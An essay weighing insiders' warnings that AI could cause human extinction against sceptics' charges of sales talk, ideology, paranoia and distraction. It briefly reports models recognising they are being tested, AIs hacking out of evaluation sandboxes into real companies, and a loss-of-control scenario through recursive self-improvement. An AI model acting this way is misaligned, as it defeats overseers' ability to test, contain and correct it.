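# Doomsday warnings from technology insiders: the sceptics' case, and how to tell a well-founded warning from speculation

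## The warnings, the people who give them, and the evidence outsiders cannot see

Some insiders in advanced technology warn that it could cause human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Insiders are people who work in, run or fund an organisation whose evidence outsiders cannot see, and the danger they describe is called an existential risk. Most current warnings concern artificial intelligence and come from frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The warnings are persuasive largely because insiders give them, but they are hard to assess because the public cannot inspect some of the evidence.

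### The statements of September 2026

The best-known recent case began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher trained in mathematics at Cambridge, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. He had spent about three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had been at Anthropic for four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and left before any of his equity there vested.

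Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. In his most widely circulated sentence, he wrote that the technology's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced a passage in which he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private.

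Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same night. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His personal estimate of the chance was above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. In a further reply quoted by NDTV, Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then carry out the next round faster.

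Coxon made the same distinction between present and future systems. He told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", in an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He said the worst current models could do was hack into something and perhaps cause a lot of damage to infrastructure.

The two men made similar but distinct claims. Coxon reported what other people believe, without a probability, over a period of about four years, while Hubinger gave his own probability over ten years. A reader could accept Hubinger's figure and still doubt the date in Coxon's post. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quickly lost this distinction by presenting Coxon's report of his colleagues' beliefs as his own claim. Coxon did make dated claims of his own in later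 interviews, but about something short of extinction. He told the Wall Street Journal that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already".

Others had given similar warnings. Fortune (2026) counted the episode as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from frontier laboratories since 2023. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of these laboratories had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Well-known figures had also been giving odds of disaster for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% and Elon Musk puts it at up to 20%, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

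### Four things a warning can convey

Posts like Coxon's can convey what insiders believe, what they have observed, what they infer from it, and what they want done. Their beliefs and observations rest directly on private information, which is evidence that the person giving the warning has, or claims to have, and the audience cannot inspect. Their inferences use private information as premises, but the reasoning can be public. Their demands for action need very little private information.

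Coxon's most quoted sentence is a claim about what his colleagues believe, so its truth does not depend on what AI later does. Most of the evidence is in what those colleagues say to one another, but some of it is public. Hubinger stated his own belief under his own name. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 poll of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced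 AI. The poll is four years old and covered the field at large, so it cannot confirm what Marks wrote about seniority inside the companies, but it makes it hard to argue that only a few people at Anthropic hold the belief. The number of people who sincerely hold it does not settle whether it is correct.

Coxon reported less first-hand evidence than the reaction to his posts might suggest. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what the pressure to race would do later. He had seen models recognise that they were being tested and reason about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This matters because if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Marks said that AIs from several developers had recently hacked their way out of secure evaluation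 environments and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to. Outsiders did not have to rely on his word, because OpenAI and Anthropic had announced break-outs of this kind about a week apart that summer, as the Associated Press account in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) records. Hubinger's remark that self-improvement was happening faster than expected also referred to something Anthropic had already said publicly. Outsiders still cannot see how the companies' unreleased models behave day to day.

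Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so everything between these observations and human extinction is inference. Pieced together from several insiders' statements, the argument runs roughly as follows:

- AI systems take over more and more of AI research. Coxon told the news agency AFP in November, in an interview that appeared in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), that this could compress decades of research into months.
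- Developers have methods that nudge AIs towards better behaviour, Marks wrote, but nothing that robustly aligns them. Insofar as there is a plan, it is to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's systems.
- If that fails, the result is a system with goals nobody intended and more ability than the people trying to supervise it.
- People then lose control of it for good. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, put this as a conditional: if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects a permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die".

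Hubinger puts the likelihood of the outcome at "above 10%", but his posts did not give a probability for each step. Once somebody has written out such an argument, an outsider can examine each step without special access. Only a few premises depend on private information, chiefly how fast unreleased systems are improving and how well current methods of control work on them. People also often disagree about whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, considers AI-driven cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone.

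Insiders' requests for action go a step further still, and Coxon's grew more definite over the autumn. In September he urged laboratory researchers to "call for different conditions" and wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. In October, according to News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026), he thought some kind of slowdown at the frontier was perhaps necessary. By November he wanted Anthropic to refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement at all, and told AFP the problem had become political rather than technical.

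Hubinger's replies contained no such request. He and Coxon shared a belief about the danger, but Coxon left the company while Hubinger continued to work on alignment there. Their choices differ on whether a relatively careful company does more good inside the race than outside it. Coxon described the staff at Anthropic as people who think that no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. Anyone can argue about that, since it depends on values and on predictions about rival companies and governments. Secret information matters only to side issues, such as Coxon's accusation that Anthropic planned to begin recursive self-improvement as early as 2027.

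### Three kinds of private information

The evidence that insiders withhold or cannot share also differs in kind, which affects what an outsider could do about it.

The simplest case is a fact kept secret, such as the test results of an unreleased model or the contents of a classified file. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public release. Outsiders therefore knew that the new model existed but could not try it. An inspector with permission can still check a secret fact by opening the file or running the model. Axios gave the insiders' access to unreleased models as a reason to take them seriously, and in the same article called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Coxon's posts contained almost no secret facts. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News whom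 Forlini quotes, objected that Coxon was not revealing any non-public information about the practices he found so concerning.

Experts cannot always explain the basis for their judgement, even when they want to. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse before anything on the chart has changed, and may be unable to say which signs she noticed. Three years of training models could give a researcher a similar feel for the pace of progress. Hubinger's figure probably rests partly on such a feel, since he published no calculation with it. Axios notes that inside a laboratory a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas the public hears it as it would hear Boeing's head of safety giving the same odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. Outsiders could not acquire this kind of judgement by reading the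 company's files. They can ask how often an expert's earlier judgements turned out right, and a nurse who has seen hundreds of patients get better or worse has a record to check. Researchers have no comparable record on superintelligence, because no one has yet observed one.

The central part of Coxon's warning is a report of what other people say in private. He wrote that he heard senior people express fears they played down in the press. He told WIRED that his colleagues considered the next year or two "crunch time for humanity" and, according to International Business Times, insisted that these were literal quotes. Someone passing on such remarks may mishear them, exaggerate them or remember only the striking ones, and the people who made them may have had poor grounds. Outsiders may also count the same opinion many times. If forty employees repeat what three senior colleagues said, an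 outsider who interviews all forty has still heard only three independent judgements. In one respect, though, private talk is easier to check than a secret file, because the people concerned can speak up, as Hubinger and Marks did within hours. Their posts are good evidence that the talk goes on, but they do not show how well founded it is.

### Terms for weighing a warning

Existential risk, as defined above, is the risk of a disaster from which there is no recovery. The term covers more than extinction, and estimates often concern different outcomes. Hubinger's figure was for AI killing all humans, the survey question was about extinction or something similarly severe, and Amodei's 25% was for things going very badly, so the three figures are not directly comparable.

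A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. "The bus will be here by half past eight" is falsifiable, because if the bus hasn't come by 8.31, the claim is false. "The bus could be here by half past eight" is much harder to refute, because even a bus that came late might have been able to come on time. Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade also contains "could", which makes it hard to refute for the same reason.

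Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about one in ten of the days she gave a 10% chance of rain. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts, because one dry day is almost no evidence of whether 10% was the right figure.

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. Someone estimating whether a new restaurant will survive its first year can start with the share of earlier restaurants in the town that did, before considering the menu or the owner's enthusiasm. The rate depends on which cases count as comparable, a set forecasters call the reference class. Restaurants on the same street, for example, may have a different survival rate from those in the town as a whole.

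A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that a dog barks on 80% of the nights when a stranger comes to the door and on 20% of the nights when nobody does. The likelihood ratio of a bark is 80 divided by 20, or 4. To use it, one multiplies the odds held beforehand by the ratio:

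odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If strangers come on one night in 21, the odds of a stranger before the bark are 1 to 20. After the bark they are 4 to 20, or a probability of one in six. The bark makes a stranger much more likely, but there is still probably nobody there. A dog that barks equally often on both sorts of night has a ratio of 1, so its barking, however loud, is no evidence of a stranger.

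People who have heard warnings like Coxon's and Hubinger's tend to take one of three views. Sceptics think the warnings are sales talk, ideology or paranoia. Others think the danger is real and that the people closest to the technology were the first to see it. A third group thinks nobody, inside or outside the laboratories, can estimate the danger.

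## The sceptical view: sales talk, ideology and fear

Sceptics accuse people like Coxon and Hubinger of advertising a product, preaching an ideology, being paranoid, and drawing attention away from the harm AI already does. The first two charges are hard to reconcile, because someone can advertise a product without believing the claims they make, while an ideologue believes them. A critic who makes both charges therefore has to say which people each one fits. The charge of distraction can be true even if everyone who gives a warning is sincere.

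### Sales talk

Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. The argument is that investors who hear that a machine might kill everyone will conclude that it must be extraordinarily powerful, and so worth funding. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, applied the same reasoning to customers in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026): they will assume that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can also handle their work email. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock-market flotations. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), thinks that the scenario sounds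 like the plot of a science fiction film and that the industry is a poor guide to where its technology is heading.

None of this requires anyone to lie. Coxon had insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, and Seymour does not doubt that he and Hubinger mean what they say. In Seymour's account, the danger also gives them a reason to carry on, because if conscientious people do not build the technology, worse people will. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". This version of the charge is about the warnings' effect on the companies, which could in principle be measured. Share prices are one possible measure, and they moved in the opposite direction. Natasha Lennard (2026), a critic of the industry, noted in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI stocks fell during the September alarm. But a few days of trading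 prove little, since other news also moves prices and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet gone public.

The warnings might also benefit AI companies by shaping regulation. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares these companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, thinks AI executives hold off regulators in a different way, by talking about enormous future harms.

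His main evidence is the European Union's AI Act. In the spring of 2023, while negotiators were still working on the law, politicians were mostly discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. That March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, though Kayser-Bril says none of the executives who signed it observed the moratorium. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of a second open letter, which warned of extinction, and praising voluntary rules designed by the companies. A few months later, on his account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril raises the possibility of a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza but thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked.

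He has shown the order of events but not that one caused the other, since politicians weaken laws for many reasons. His comparison with nuclear power also creates a problem for his argument. He writes that the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of catastrophe, and he offers this as proof that the AI companies are doing something new. But if warning of danger is a good way to advertise a technology's power, reactor builders have neglected it for decades. Perhaps AI companies discovered something that the nuclear industry missed, or perhaps talk of catastrophe usually does an industry more harm than good.

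The best reply to the charge starts from the public statements of the richest technology companies, nearly all of which played down the danger for years. If talk of extinction sold AI, the companies with the most AI to sell should have talked about it most. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. Jensen Huang arguably had more to gain from the AI boom than anyone, since his company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips used to train large models, yet he compared the technology to a microwave oven.

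Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is a harder case. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his September 2024 essay about the coming age of intelligence did not mention extinction. Defenders of the warnings take this as a sign that commercial success makes executives talk less about danger. A cynic can read the same history as a start-up frightening people while it needed money and attention, then reassuring them once it had customers. Altman's record on regulation supports the cynic's reading. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* records that within fifteen months he went from telling Congress that regulation was essential to lobbying against a minor safety provision.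 But the record does not fit Kayser-Bril's theory well. If the companies meant their talk of future danger to keep regulators away, it had the opposite effect in California, where legislators took it seriously and drafted Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have set binding safety rules for the most advanced models, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it.

Altman changed direction again in September 2026, when he joined Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in calling for a slowdown. By then his company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors had more reason to be suspicious of his statements than they did in 2015.

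The fear is also older than the companies. Philip Ball, a science writer who scorns the warnings, traces it in Prospect from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which manufactured workers rebel and wipe out humanity, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Seymour adds that fear of what DeepMind might do after Google bought it was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. But an old and sincere belief can still become commercially useful, and Seymour and Serazio's argument requires only that. Their charge fits an executive who is about to take his company public much better than it fits Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his equity vested.

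### Ideology

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American company that sells data and AI software to governments and businesses. On 16 September 2026 he told Fox News that the AI laboratories had come under the influence of "a doomsday cult" (quoted in Townhall, 2026). He identified the cult as effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out by evidence and calculation how they can do the most good. He said its followers had been prophesying the end of humanity since the early 2000s, when there was hardly any AI, and that their prophecies therefore had no basis in technical reality. He contrasted their wish to build a "machine god" with the practical work of using AI to create jobs and make America prosperous.

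Sankar has a commercial interest in this contrast. Palantir sells the practical kind of AI that he recommends, and strict rules or a general slowdown could cost it business. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* makes a similar point about Peter Thiel, who was among the first to warn against overregulating AI out of fear and who has invested in both Palantir and OpenAI. The article says these investments make Thiel's warning easy to dismiss, but that it still deserves an answer. Sankar's argument deserves one too. The dates he gives also weaken the charge that the doomsday warnings are sales talk, because the believers had nothing to sell in the early 2000s.

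Critics at the opposite end of politics have also compared these warnings to religion. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* describes a small group who believe, with religious certainty, that a superintelligence will soon arrive and take over the world. The article says the researcher who resigned put the chance of extinction above 10%, but that figure was Hubinger's. Someone who gives humanity nearly a 90% chance of surviving the decade is not certain of doom. The description better fits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

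Ball and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, object to the way journalists decide who counts as an expert. Ball writes that reporters took Coxon and Hubinger at their word because they assumed that the two men, who build the technology, must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was not unreasonable, the presenter said only "Wow". Bender says that reporters listen in amazement to people inside the industry, whether they promise paradise or ruin, and label everyone else "sceptics". Ball argues that the optimists and the pessimists share an ideology, since both proclaim that the technology is awesome and the men who make it are exceptional.

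This complaint is stronger because the extinction argument depends on more than machine learning. Somebody who trains language models knows a great deal about how they learn and misbehave. But an argument that everyone will die also needs premises about biology, weapons, the behaviour of governments and the resilience of food supplies, and a machine-learning researcher may know no more about these than any other well-read person. Ball adds that AI researchers have long held views of the human mind that the scientists who study it reject. In the 1950s, some of the field's founders took skill at chess as a good sign of human-like intelligence and expected machines that could think like people within a couple of decades. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, and it won by sheer calculation. Ball and Bender have shown that reporters should consult more kinds of expert,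 but not what those experts would conclude.

The usual answer to such charges is that a belief's origin does not settle whether it is true. Philosophers call the opposite assumption the genetic fallacy. A man who expects rain because his horoscope predicted it may be right, but his forecast gives his neighbours no evidence about the weather, because he would have made it whether or not rain was coming. In the terms introduced earlier, its likelihood ratio is 1. If Sankar is right that laboratory staff would fear superintelligence whatever their experiments showed, outsiders should give that fear no weight as evidence. They would then have to judge the argument for the danger without relying on its proponents' conviction.

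Whether Sankar is right depends on how people came to the belief. Recruitment gives him some support, because people who already feared AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic and probably attracted employees who felt the same. Agreement inside these companies therefore partly reflects who applied for jobs there. But recruitment cannot fully explain the belief. The 2022 AI Impacts survey found some fear of extinction among machine-learning researchers in general, and Hinton had made his name in neural networks decades before effective altruism existed.

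Sankar's point about timing is weaker than he supposes. He treats a belief that is older than the technology as one that cannot rest on evidence about it, but a theory stated early can be checked against what happens later. A doctor who said before a drug reached the market that it would damage the liver would be speculating at the time. Patients' liver tests would later count for or against her prediction, and nobody would fault her for making it before there were any patients.

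### Paranoia

In medicine, paranoia is a persistent and unfounded belief that other people intend harm. In *The Paranoid Style in American Politics*, the historian Richard Hofstadter (1964) borrowed the word to describe how some sane people argue, with a combination of heated exaggeration, suspicion and conspiratorial fantasy. He found this style in the panic over the Bavarian Illuminati in the 1790s, in later campaigns against Freemasons and Catholics, and in Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for Communists in the 1950s.

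People who argue in this style, as Hofstadter describes them, believe that a vast conspiracy is at work and that civilisation has reached a turning point. Sometimes they set a date, as Robert Welch, who led the anti-Communist John Birch Society, did in 1951 when he announced that Stalin would attack in October 1952. They picture the enemy as "a kind of amoral superman" who causes depressions and disasters on purpose, so they think nothing important happens by accident or through incompetence. Because they see him as wholly evil, they refuse to compromise with him. They give special authority to renegades, such as former Masons or runaway nuns, who have seen the enemy's secrets from inside and can confirm what everyone suspected. They also collect evidence obsessively. McCarthy's 96-page pamphlet on his own cause had 313 footnotes, and Hofstadter thought that people arguing this way ended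 up with a picture of the world that was more coherent than the world itself.

He meant the term as an insult, but he wrote that style has more to do with how people believe an idea than with whether it is true, and that people can defend a sound programme in the paranoid style. Even McCarthy's followers started from the fact that lax security had let some Communists into government.

In everyday speech the word often just means being too frightened. Critics who use it in this sense about the technology industry tend to point to the shelters of the very rich. The writer Douglas Rushkoff tells the best-known story in *Survival of the Richest*. He accepted a fee of about half his annual salary as a professor to speak about the future of technology at a private resort. He expected a hundred or so bankers, but his audience was five wealthy men from the world of hedge funds, who asked whether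 New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from the climate crisis. The head of a brokerage house, who had nearly finished building an underground bunker, wanted to know how to keep control of his guards after "the Event". The men considered putting secret combination locks on the food, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, or replacing them with robots. Rushkoff suggested treating the guards well now, which amused the men but did not persuade them.

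Rushkoff did not name the five men, so nobody else can check what they said, and his story has changed slightly. In 2018 he said they came from the top of the hedge-fund world. Liptak's *Post apocalyptic studies for the .01%* quotes a 2022 version in which they also come from "tech investing" and at least two are billionaires. In the 2018 account, the Event could be environmental collapse, social unrest, a nuclear explosion, an unstoppable virus or a devastating hack, but a rogue superintelligence is not mentioned. The conversation is therefore poor evidence about what AI researchers fear.

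Rushkoff doubts that fear is the right word. He told BBC Science Focus' *Here are the new luxury (and very weird) doomsday bunkers* that rich men had shown him their plans "not with horror but glee", as though a private refuge were the prize for winning the game. In WBUR's *Survival of the Richest* (2022), he said that most of them were wishing for the apocalypse. He calls their outlook "The Mindset", which Publishers Weekly's *Survival of the Richest* explains as the belief that enough money can protect people from the damage they are causing. If he is right, these men want shelters so they can be free of other people, and are using the disaster mainly as an excuse.

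RTÉ's *Bunker Mentality* collects what is known about named billionaires. Thiel received New Zealand citizenship in 2011 after spending only 12 days there, and he planned a large lodge set into the hills of the South Island. Planners rejected it because it would spoil the landscape. Zuckerberg has been building a compound of about 1,400 acres in Hawaii at an estimated cost of $270 million. It includes a 5,000-square-foot underground shelter that seems to have blast-resistant doors, an escape hatch and its own supplies of food and energy. He says it is a little shelter, essentially like a basement. Very rich people also have to worry about kidnappers, and $270 million is a small part of Zuckerberg's fortune, so he may be only mildly concerned. He has also called fear of an AI takeover hysterical.

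Altman fits the stereotype better. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes him listing guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks from the Israeli army and land at Big Sur that he could fly to. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid against radioactive iodine. Most of this equipment would be useful in a nuclear war or an epidemic, but it is hard to see how a gas mask would help against a hostile superintelligence.

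Michael Cohen, a writer based in Sydney, attributes billionaires' bunkers to miscalibrated risk, which he explicitly distinguishes from paranoia, in Pearls and Irritations' *Why billionaires building doomsday bunkers can’t predict the next global catastrophe*. He cites the availability heuristic, studied by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which is the habit of judging an event likely because it is easy to picture. Nuclear war is easier to picture than the slow decay of public institutions. Cohen adds that people who are used to controlling their surroundings find the thought of losing control especially distressing, and that people who no longer worry about rent have time to worry about remote disasters. A shelter comforts them on all three counts. His account is plausible, but he cites no study of billionaires and gives no figures to support his claim that the fears of the rich do not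 follow real danger. It also fits wealthy executives better than researchers who fear the systems they work on every day.

The AI warnings match Hofstadter's description in several ways. The stakes are as high as they could be. The warnings include a turning point, which Coxon's colleagues reportedly placed in the next year or two and called "crunch time for humanity", and a rough date, "by the end of the decade". Coxon himself was the renegade, and much of the authority the press gave him came from where he had worked. The amoral superman has a counterpart in superintelligence, which nobody can outwit and which has no conscience.

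Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings largely lack a conspiracy. Hofstadter's writers traced disasters to somebody's evil will, whereas Coxon and Hubinger describe frightened people in competing companies who build something dangerous because they expect others to build it anyway. In their account, the machine's bad goals are an unintended result of faulty training. Hubinger thought his own employer was trying its best, and a paranoid would be unlikely to say that about the organisation at the centre of the danger. Neither man demanded total victory. Coxon asked for a slowdown or a temporary ban, and Hubinger stayed in his job. Hubinger also differs from Hofstadter's writers in accepting that he could be wrong, since he thought the disaster would probably not happen.

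Coxon's accusation that executives said one thing to the press and another in private resembles the hidden truth that a paranoid claims to expose, but Hubinger and Marks openly confirmed the private opinions. Some versions of the charge that the warnings are sales talk fit Hofstadter's pattern more closely than Coxon's accusation does, because they attribute the spread of an old and widely held fear to the cunning of a few executives. Kayser-Bril avoided this by setting aside the idea of a secret meeting.

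The believers' tone doesn't show whether they would accept evidence against their theory, because that depends on the theory's logic. By Hofstadter's own principle, their tone doesn't show whether the theory is true either.

### Distraction

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Ball's article for Prospect against designing rules for "a future fantasy". He thinks regulators who do so stop noticing who holds power and neglect the difficult job of governing today's technology. Lennard declines to discuss what executives believe, and writes that whatever their motives, talk of extinction is "highly convenient" for companies that would prefer not to answer for the harm their products already do. She also finds the timing suspicious, because the executives called for a slowdown just as Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centres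 and New York was banning AI from its classrooms.

Critics had been saying much the same since at least 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors granted in *Fears about AI’s existential risk are overdone, says a group of experts* that most researchers who raised the alarm were sincere, but feared that the alarm would distract regulators, the public, companies and other researchers from surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions. Most recently, Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* raised the concern that talk of extinction draws attention away from very serious disasters that would leave survivors. On this view, people who argue over exactly how a language model would make a virus that kills everyone are neglecting the risk of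 a war in which both sides use AI.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made a moral version of this charge in an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She said that AI systems already threaten low-paid workers and others with little power. In her view, waiting for a danger that also includes the most privileged person in the world implies that the threats to everyone else do not count until then. Her point is about whose suffering moves governments to act. The reply that a disaster that killed everyone would also kill the poor, usually first, does not fully answer it.

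Most of these critics assume that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of that assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another group read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely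 these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms by 0.18 points, though the effect in the third was smaller and not statistically reliable. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

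One result went the other way in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the number because that many tests will produce some striking results by chance. After the correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. They asked the same question in the larger third experiment and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within what chance would produce, so the earlier drop was probably a fluke.

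The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. Critics like Stilgoe and Kayser-Bril are worried about something the experiments did not measure. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so extinction could displace other subjects without changing anyone's opinion of them. Hoes and Gilardi also had to ask participants about present harms to measure their concern, which would have brought those harms back to mind. Such a survey would miss a distraction that works by keeping people from thinking about a subject. To detect one, researchers would have to count things like bills, hearings and inspectors before and after the alarm, and compare the changes with those in places where the alarm was quieter. Kayser-Bril's account of the AI Act is a first step, but it covers a single law and has no comparison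 case.

Warnings about extinction may also be ineffective as a distraction. Philip Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to take a bigger part in governing AI, complain that such messages have not produced lasting mobilisation. They suggest that people prefer not to think about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. Extinction would then be a weak choice of subject for a company hoping to distract voters from unemployment, although legislators may be easier to distract than voters.

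The two sets of concerns can even support each other. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others too. Some policies would serve both groups. For instance, a law requiring companies to report serious failures would be useful to people worried about fraud and to people worried about loss of control. The concerns do compete for money when, for example, a research agency divides a fixed budget, and there the critics have a real argument about priorities. To win it, they would need to show that the future danger is improbable or that little can be done about it now. Showing that it is distant is not enough, because governments regularly spend money on distant dangers.

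### What a motive can discredit

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her roof is about to fail and offers to replace it for a large sum. Because he would profit from the job, she has good reason to get a second opinion, but no reason to think the roof is sound.

The odds formula shows why. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1% chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 99. If an expert with nothing to gain would sound the alarm 60% of the time when the danger is real and 6% of the time when it is not, the expert's warning has a likelihood ratio of 10. It raises the listener's odds to 10 to 99, or about 9%. If the warning instead comes from a company that profits from fear, and that would sound the alarm 60% of the time when the danger is real and 50% of the time when it is not, the ratio is only 1.2 and the listener's estimate rises to about 1.2%. If the company would give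 the warning equally often either way, the estimate stays at 1%.

In this example, the charge of self-interest can cancel almost everything the listener learned from the warning, but it cannot make her think the danger less likely than she did before she heard it. That would happen only if the warning were more probable when the danger is unreal than when it is real. This could be the case if companies talked of doom mainly when their products were disappointing, since each new warning would then be a small sign of weakness. Serazio thinks the industry's sales pitch has grown more frenzied as its finances have become more precarious, but neither he nor the other critics offer evidence that companies talk of doom more when their products disappoint.

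The same reasoning applies to people who offer reassurance. Huang would probably have called AI harmless whether or not it was, and Sankar's company has customers to keep. A listener who discounts Altman's alarm because of his interests should discount their reassurance for the same reason. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, which is otherwise scathing about the warnings, concedes that having extreme worries "is not a sign of being wrong". In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental doomsaying complain that arguments about psychology and corporate conspiracy have replaced careful work on the risk itself.

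Sceptics also have arguments about the risk itself. Seymour writes in Jacobin that a language model no more has goals than a thermostat does. Researchers say that a model "wants" something because this helps them predict what it will do. The theory of extinction, he says, then relies on an unstated assumption that these "wants" are real causes, which can produce further goals such as staying switched on. If he is right, the theory fails at an early step, even if its supporters are sincere and disinterested.

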